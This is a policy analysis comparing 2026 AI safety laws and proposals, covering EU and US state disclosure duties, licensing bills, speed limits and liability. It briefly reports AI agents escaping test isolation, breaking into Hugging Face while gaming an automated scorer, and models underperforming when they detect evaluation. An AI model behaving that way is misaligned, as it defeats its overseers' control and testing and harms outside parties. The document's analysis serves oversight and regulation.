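The AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every developer of such a model must keep technical documents, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. If the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, the developer must also attack it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and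 its hardware from hackers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control among the risks. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model still has these duties.

In 2025, independent experts drew up a Code of Practice that developers can use to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Its chapter on safety and security covers threats from a company's own staff as well as from hackers. According to ASIS International, it calls for measures such as multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing accounts.

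The three state laws follow one template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 101*, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

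| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | As in California | As in California |
| What they must write | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training material, tests and risk assessments | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | As in California, plus a registration every two years | As in California, plus a yearly registration and a yearly independent audit |
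| Risks from internal use | Part of the risk assessment, though lawyers dispute how far | Summary to the state every three months | Summary to the state every three months | Summary to the state every three months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
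| Start | Duties on 2 August 2025, fines on 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit on 1 January 2028 |

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model in February 2027, starts using it for research in March and releases it in May. The laws would then apply in this order:

1. Its safety framework must already describe how it decides whether a model is safe enough for extensive internal use.
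2. In the spring it sends the three states a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. In New York and Illinois the summary is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.
3. By the day of release it publishes a transparency report. This summarises the risk assessments and their results, and describes how far outside evaluators took part.
4. If a serious incident happens, it has 72 hours to inform New York and Illinois, or 24 hours to inform a suitable authority if somebody's life is in immediate danger.

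The public therefore learns about the model in May, after Anthropic has been using it for two months. Officials may know sooner, but the summary doesn't give them the power to stop Anthropic from using it.

### What counts as an incident

A developer might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under a law like New York's. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in New York's law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

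Only the fourth kind might fit. OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. A lawyer could still argue that exploiting a gap in a network is not deception, or that the attack did not make a catastrophe much more likely. A lower reporting threshold would produce more reports about minor faults but give officials earlier warning.

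An official quoted in Foo (2026) confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the European Commission about the summer's incidents before the news became public.

### Making developers keep their own rules

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked only its reputation. New York and Illinois will be able to fine a large developer for failing to follow its published framework. They also forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

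But the developer still writes the framework. It has to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't set them. It may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to stop training, as it did in February 2026. Fines for broken promises may even lead developers to promise less, because a company that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to fine than one that promises to stop at a particular test score.

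Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe and justify the cuts as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

Illinois' yearly audit goes further than the White House Accord. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The auditor also judges whether the company has followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

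### Which developers should the law cover?

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to apply. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know which duties they will have. But computing gets cheaper, so a fixed limit will come to cover many ordinary models. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years. A more efficient training method could also produce a dangerous model below the limit.

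A trigger based on capability tracks the danger more closely than one based on training compute. The AI Act classes a model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American limit. The Commission can also consider other signs of a model's abilities. But someone, usually the developer, has to test for those abilities, and a model may perform below its actual ability when it detects that it is being tested.

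The third option is the size of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate the few large businesses at the frontier and not particular models. Their case has three main parts:

- Modern AI systems combine several models with other software, and become more capable when they have more computing power to run on. The properties of a single model say less and less about the danger.
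- Many risks come from the company's conduct. It may guard its research secrets badly, for instance, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging a safety system.
- Technology changes quickly, and officials would find it hard to keep a definition of dangerous models up to date. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change so fast.

One suggested trigger for these duties is a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. New York moved partly in this direction when it replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test, a change that the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes.

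The weak point of the state laws is that they may not cover a small developer with a dangerous model. Whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, after growing by 1,089% in a year, so it must have been about $386 million in 2024. If the laws had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would not have counted as a large developer when it released Claude Opus 4, a model it considered risky enough to need its third level of safeguards.

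Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would handle this case better than a revenue trigger, because frontier developers spend heavily before they earn much. It would still miss a small team that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model or altered an open-weight one. The state laws partly fill this gap by placing some duties on every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. Smaller developers above that threshold must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but they don't have to publish a safety framework or their risk assessments. A law could also let officials add a company to the list of covered developers when tests of its model raise concerns.

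### When a fine is large enough

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

size of the fine × chance of having to pay it > gain from breaking the rule

The maximum European fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so for a fast-growing company it can be very small compared with current revenue. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including roughly $17 billion in the third quarter. If fourth-quarter revenue is the same, the year's total will be about $50 billion. A fine imposed in December 2026 could be at most $138 million, or 3% of 2025 revenue. In January 2027, the limit would rise to about $1.5 billion.

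Suppose a company of Anthropic's size could release a model six weeks earlier by skipping a risk assessment that the AI Act requires. At the third-quarter rate, it sells about $7.8 billion of AI in six weeks. Assume it keeps half of any extra revenue after paying to run the model. The table uses the maximum fine of $1.5 billion and three assumed chances of having to pay it.

| Chance of paying the maximum fine | Expected fine | Increase in six weeks' sales that would cover it |
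|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150 million | 4% |
| 30% | $450 million | 12% |
| 100% | $1.5 billion | 38% |

Customers do switch quickly, but it is unclear whether a six-week lead would raise sales by 12%. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a partisan source relaying a Wall Street Journal chart, reports that OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out. It then fell to the mid-30s, which means Anthropic's share grew by more than half. This is weak evidence about the value of time alone, because the figures come from a single service, OpenRouter, and OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

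The long-term gain from a lead could matter more than six weeks of sales. Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public. If a lead raised the company's value by 1%, the gain would be $14 billion, about nine times the maximum fine. By this estimate, the fine could deter a developer from skipping a minor document, but not from cutting corners at a moment that might decide the race.

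The chance of detection is also uncertain. Before the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Hugging Face noticed the July break-in because it was the victim. If a developer skips a risk assessment and nothing goes wrong, there is no victim to report it, so the office would have to rely on documents or insiders. The office has since set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

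The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If the EU accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's sales, six weeks without that market would cost it about $1.6 billion in revenue, slightly more than the maximum fine. The Commission has shown that it will penalise large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million in total under another law, the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its own services. Both the fines and the fear of further orders may have contributed to that change.

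The American penalties are much smaller. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in under 25. A developer would have to commit about 500 violations in New York before its fines could match the European maximum. These penalties can matter only through their side effects. A lawsuit by an attorney general would embarrass the company and alarm its investors, and it might uncover documents. Many managers will also obey a law without calculating the fine.

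### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models, who had to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The second went to 30 or more other companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material and had not joined informal talks about compliance. The recipients included Chinese companies, but the Commission has not published their names.

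The summer's break-ins led to closer scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (KultureGeek, 2026) reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since.

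Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not penalised either company by then. An investigation could cause a dispute with the United States, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

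The case may depend on whether the AI Act covers testing. The act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that it doesn't apply to a model until the developer puts the model on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

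If the lawyers are right, Europe's law barely covers internal deployment. The official's reading gives developers a reason to contain their models, but officials could act only after containment failed. Accepting the argument about risk assessment would improve safety most, because the Commission could then ask, before any escape occurred, what a developer had done to prevent one.

### More paperwork, but is it safer?

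The requests show that more than 30 companies had not published a training summary a year after the duty to do so began. Some of them may not have broken the law, since models already on the market in August 2025 have a longer deadline. The most advanced developers seem to do better, at least in what they publish. New York's legislature acknowledged in the text of the RAISE Act that the major companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, although not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. A legal duty to publish mainly prevents those companies from stopping.

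Even a complete set of documents would be little evidence of safety. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, SB 53 had been in force for six months and the AI Act's duties for almost a year. OpenAI had a safety framework, but its monitoring did not cover the tests in question, and a duty to describe safeguards would not necessarily reveal such a gap. The attack shows that developers can have the required kinds of document and still lose control of their models. This one failure doesn't show that the laws are useless, since nobody knows what would have happened without them.

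Replies to the Commission could provide better evidence if they show that a company extended its monitoring, delayed a test or repaired a fault because it had to reply. Incident records might also help later. New York's office must produce its first yearly report on incidents in 2028, and Illinois' agency in 2029. Both reports will combine incidents without naming companies, so readers may be unable to tell which developers are improving.

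### Compliance costs and the patchwork of state laws

None of the four laws sets a waiting period, so the main direct cost is staff time. If a developer employed 50 people on compliance at $500,000 each, it would spend $25 million a year. That is about 0.05% of Anthropic's likely revenue for 2026, but 5% of revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. These figures are assumed, but they illustrate why lawmakers exempt smaller companies from the most extensive duties.

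Companies also object to having to follow different rules in each state. The law firm Skadden takes up this complaint in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which describes an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) contrasts New York's 72-hour limit for incident reports with California's 15 days. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, and companies must deal with a different office in each state.

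For frontier developers, though, the three laws are similar enough that the burden of complying with all of them looks small. A company can write one framework, send every incident report within 72 hours and use the Illinois audit to check its compliance in the other states. New York will also accept incident reports made under a federal scheme that is at least as strict. Illinois will accept compliance with such a scheme for its wider duties if the scheme includes a comparable audit.

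Making state laws more uniform has weakened penalties in New York. When the state brought its act closer to California's, it cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A federal law could spare developers the repeated filings, but if Congress copied the states' penalties along with their duties, developers would lose little by ignoring it.

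## Government permission and speed limits

All four of these laws let a developer carry on while officials read its documents, whereas licensing makes the developer wait for approval. The difference matters most when officials are slow or unsure. A developer that only has to file a report can put its model into use before anyone reads the report, but one that needs approval must hold the model back until officials decide.

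Many American proposals fall between the two. They would give officials a veto, so a developer may go ahead unless the government objects. Speed limits instead restrict how fast a developer may improve its models, even if officials would accept each model individually.

The US government began controlling releases in June 2026 without a licensing law. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would give it clear legal powers to do so.

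### Where a developer could need permission

Requiring permission to train a model is the earliest possible check. Officials can refuse before the developer has paid for the training run and before there is a model to steal or misuse. But because they are judging a plan, they have to guess what the new model will be able to do. They can examine only the amount of computing, the security of the data centre and the behaviour of earlier models. They will also miss abilities that the developer adds later, for example by giving the finished model better tools or more time to reason.

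A government could require developers to get permission before they use a new model internally. The model would already be trained, so evaluators could test it, and officials could block a faulty model before it helps build its successor. But evaluators have to run a model to test it, and it can cause harm while it runs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a permit for internal use would have come too late to prevent the break-in unless officials had also set conditions for the test.

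The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in meets neither condition.

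Officials have the most evidence about a model at release, and the developer has the most to lose then if they refuse permission. A release check can keep a strong hacking model away from criminals. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, officials can still order it off the market later. They can't recall an open-weight model, because people keep their copies, so release is the last chance to stop it. A release check doesn't prevent harm inside the company in the months before release.

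A government could license the company as well as its models. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters that companies would have to renew every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would still need approval before release. A charter lets officials consider a company's conduct over many years. But revoking it would close the whole business, which officials may hesitate to do over one bad model.

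### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

The Trump administration had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the administration changed its mind in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

In early June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. In it, he asked developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". He also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests for the review.

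*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government then imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the public. The government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. At the end of the month the Commerce Department lifted the controls but reserved the right to reconsider.

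The government's reason was security. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and defenders can fix more of them if they get the model first. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together on cybersecurity.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, accepts that these dangers are serious. But in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argues that the order, though called voluntary, had created compulsory licensing. His main complaint is that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He expected the officials to refuse every request for general release until they had a standard. The essay includes a note that it does not give OpenAI's views.

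He was too pessimistic about that, since the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models within weeks. But outsiders could not tell what Anthropic had done to get them lifted, or what the next developer would have to do. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late July the White House had shared draft standards with the developers but had not published them. It also cites a Bloomberg report that officials were considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers.

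Nobody has shown that the June restrictions prevented an attack. They could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in the following month, because they limited only customers' access.

In September Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). But his administration has gone further than any before it in deciding which models the public may use.

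### The three bills

The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act share a basic structure, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have advanced models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to Targeted News Service. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, but one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised it.

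| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat; the Republican who co-led the July version has not formally joined |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model needs before release | To meet government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard |
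| Who can block it | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government, if it finds the model dangerous |
| Internal use | Tests before internal use as well as before release | Approval applies to release | The July version let the Commerce Secretary suspend development in an emergency |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Only MONITOR is a licensing system in the strict sense. If a developer wanted to release a model while evaluators still disagreed about whether it was safe, the developer would have to wait under MONITOR. Under FRONTIER, the developer could probably go ahead, because it would have no federal standard to meet and officials would need grounds to stop the release. Under SAFE, the outcome would depend on how demanding the government's standards were.

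SAFE is stricter in another way, because its tests come before internal use. It would also make developers liable for some harm their models do to outsiders.

The sponsors disagree about who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who supports FRONTIER, argues in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that fixed rules go out of date and that competing verifiers would adapt faster. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that this plan could go wrong if developers choose and pay the verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could test models faster and more independently than a new private industry could. SAFE takes that approach, but the government would have to find the evaluators.

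The sponsors now agree on state laws. As introduced in July, FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, so Illinois could keep its yearly audit requirement if it is stricter than the federal one.

SAFE's biggest problem is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in March 2027, routine testing would begin in September 2028. By comparison, Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months.

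### Will any of it become law?

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may get help from some Republicans. But Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). He could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

California may move sooner. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom has sent to the state legislature, which returns on 7 December. They would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, put independent evaluators in charge of continuous oversight, and limit the computing power a company can use for AI research done by AI systems. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to carry them out. Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research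 might be possible by the summer of 2027, before most of SAFE would be in force. A state law could be in force by then, though other forecasters would call his date far too early.

### How a speed limit would work

Safety tests alone would leave developers racing, as Gan's model suggests. A speed limit deals with this directly, but officials need something to measure.

| Proposal | What officials would measure | Work that could continue |
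|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Days from the end of training until a model helps to improve later ones | Safety and compliance work with the new model; all research with older models |
| SAFE's bounds on capability | How fast test results rise | Research that stays under the limit |
| SAFE's bounds on inputs | Computing and other resources that go into development | Any research within the allowance |
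| California's recommended cap | Computing that AI systems use to do AI research | Research by people, and services for customers |
| OpenAI's proposed ceiling | How far a model's intelligence exceeds that of humans | Work at or below the current ceiling |

#### The waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones. He proposes narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work, and would let a government agency extend the wait considerably. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the time is meant for safety tests and better security. Anthropic is trying the idea on a small scale with its own 14-day wait.

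Suppose a team would need 180 days to build its next model with the help of the old one. The table shows what a 90-day wait does if the new model would speed up the work.

| Speed of research with the new model | Time to the next model without a wait | With a 90-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 164 days | 172 days | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 90 days | 135 days | 45 days |
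| 10 times as fast | 18 days | 99 days | 81 days |

So the rule slows development only a little while AI is a modest help, but a great deal if each model could quickly build the next. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. But the wait becomes somewhat less effective once older models can also build successors quickly. If the permitted model can build a successor in 60 days, a team can finish another generation before the 90 days are over. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the wait's initial length.

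An inspector could check compliance from records of who used the model and for what. Some cases would be hard to judge, such as when an engineer uses the new model to repair software that both the safety team and the training team rely on. A developer could also avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more powerful than the last. The rule would have to cover customers too, or a rival could buy access to the model for its own AI research.

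Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a broader objection by asking whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would apply to a coding agent that improves training software, or to one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Unless the law specifies whether it covers such cases, developers can't be sure what it forbids. A waiting period partly avoids this problem because it temporarily bars the new model from all such work, regardless of how much a person is involved.

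#### Limits on capability and computing

SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on growth in capability or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also demand a certain amount of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

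A limit on capability most directly targets what people worry about. For instance, officials might let the best score on Epoch AI's index rise by at most eight points a year, about half the recent pace. But a developer learns a model's score only after training it. The index also averages many skills, so hacking ability could rise sharply while the overall score barely changed.

Computing is easier to count in advance, but more efficient methods would weaken a limit on it, as they weaken the compute thresholds in existing laws. A mild limit might also achieve very little, as in Gan's model. California's cap is narrower, since it applies to research that AI systems do themselves, but officials would have to distinguish computing used for that research from computing used for ordinary coding help.

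#### OpenAI's rising ceiling

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People Must Remain in Control of the Future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They propose limiting how much smarter than people an AI may be, and raising the limit as safety methods improve. According to UA.News, a company would have to show that it had dealt with the next level's risks before moving up to it. The first requirement would be that people can see and understand what the model is doing.

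OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of four means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly. But OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admits that companies calculate it in different ways, and nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to being smarter than a human. A regulator could use it to notice that a model is a large improvement on the last one, but could hardly use it to decide whether the new model is safe.

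The essay does not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling. Amodei's proposal is more definite. He would forbid companies to train or deploy models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, and let an agency set the levels. That is close to the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

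A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Regulators would have to decide when a broadly capable model counts as superintelligent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first and partly because of the benefits he expects from AI.

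### Would the leading companies write the rules?

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for licensing than for disclosure. An established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits for approval, but a newcomer with only one model has nothing to sell. Large companies also have more lawyers, and their staff know more about the technology than most officials do. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that these companies would write the rules and close the market to newcomers (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Such suspicions are harder to dispel because OpenAI once openly campaigned for licensing (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

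The bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in October is the best evidence of what a leading company wants in a law, and it hardly fits this story. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws.

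Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER. He thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. If this was an attempt at capture, Anthropic was trying to protect itself from the regulator rather than shut out small competitors. Public criticism seems to have had some effect, because six weeks later Amodei was asking for speed limits and for states to be free to go further than federal law.

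Lawmakers can reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting them. FRONTIER's duties depend on a developer's size and its spending on AI research, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like the state laws' revenue test, these thresholds could miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

### Too much power, too little expertise

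Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The events of June 2026 give this objection some force. If officials can refuse a model without published criteria, they can favour a friendly company or punish a critic, and nobody can prove it. Ball adds that restricted access leaves the strongest AI to groups that are already powerful, including the federal government.

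A narrow power is harder to abuse, but officials could seldom use the one in Anthropic's October draft, because they could seldom prove before release that a disaster was imminent. It seems better to give them a broader power and make them explain how they use it. A law could require published standards, a deadline for each decision, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" in SAFE, though whether the bill provides it will depend on the final text.

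These protections help only if officials understand what they are approving. In June, Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience in frontier AI. A new director of CAISI who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic lost the job within days, and the rest of the staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement has force only if CAISI has enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

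That would be a lot of work. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. If CAISI had taken 30 days to review each, it would have had three or four reviews open at once for Google alone. It could examine minor updates more quickly and keep full reviews for large advances in capability, but someone would need the expertise to tell them apart. If there are too few experts, releases can face long delays when they need explicit approval, or go ahead without meaningful review when no response counts as approval.

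### What approval did for medicines

American drug regulation shows what can happen in both cases. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety, which kept the drug off the market. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where the company had only given samples to doctors.

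The old law had worked because one official was stubborn. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that the change more than halved the number of new drugs without clearly improving their quality. New drugs also became rarer in Britain at the same time, so the American law was probably not the only cause of the decline.

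Thirty years later Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, on the condition that the agency meet review deadlines. Approval times fell by roughly half during the 1990s. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost no more than about 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to need serious warnings later or to leave the market for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of that paper's data.

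Fees could pay for AI reviewers too, and would probably shorten the wait for approval. The comparison with drugs is less helpful for deciding how cautious those reviewers should be. An unsafe drug harms the people who take it, and the harm mostly ends when sales stop. A model that escaped its developer's control, or passed a hidden fault to its successors, might be much harder to withdraw, so a wrong approval could do far more harm.

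Delay may also do more harm with AI. Ball points out that a frontier model earns back much of its cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that developers improve their safeguards by seeing how people use a model. A waiting period on internal research avoids most of this harm, because customers can use the new model while its developer waits.

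## Liability, insurance and purchasing power

Under liability law, a court can order a developer to compensate the people its model harms, and the prospect of paying should make the developer more careful beforehand. Unlike licensing, liability does not require officials to judge a model before they know what harm it will do. But the deterrent is weaker when victims are less likely to identify the right company, win in court and collect the money. Insurers, customers and investors can also make carelessness expensive, though they sometimes reward speed instead.

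### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence rule makes a developer pay for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful.

Suppose extra testing costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing prevents an expected $50 million of harm, so it is worth doing. A strictly liable developer will pay for it, because it saves $30 million on average. Under negligence, the developer will pay only if it thinks a court would find it unreasonable to skip the testing.

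To decide whether a company was negligent, courts often look at what others in the same business do. That is a poor guide when the few frontier developers are all in a hurry. If none of them isolates its test systems properly, a court may decide that poor isolation is normal. A negligence rule also gives developers little reason to invent better precautions, since they can't be blamed for not using a method that doesn't exist. Under strict liability, a developer that invents a better precaution pays for fewer accidents, but it must also pay for those it could not have prevented at a sensible cost, which may drive out small companies.

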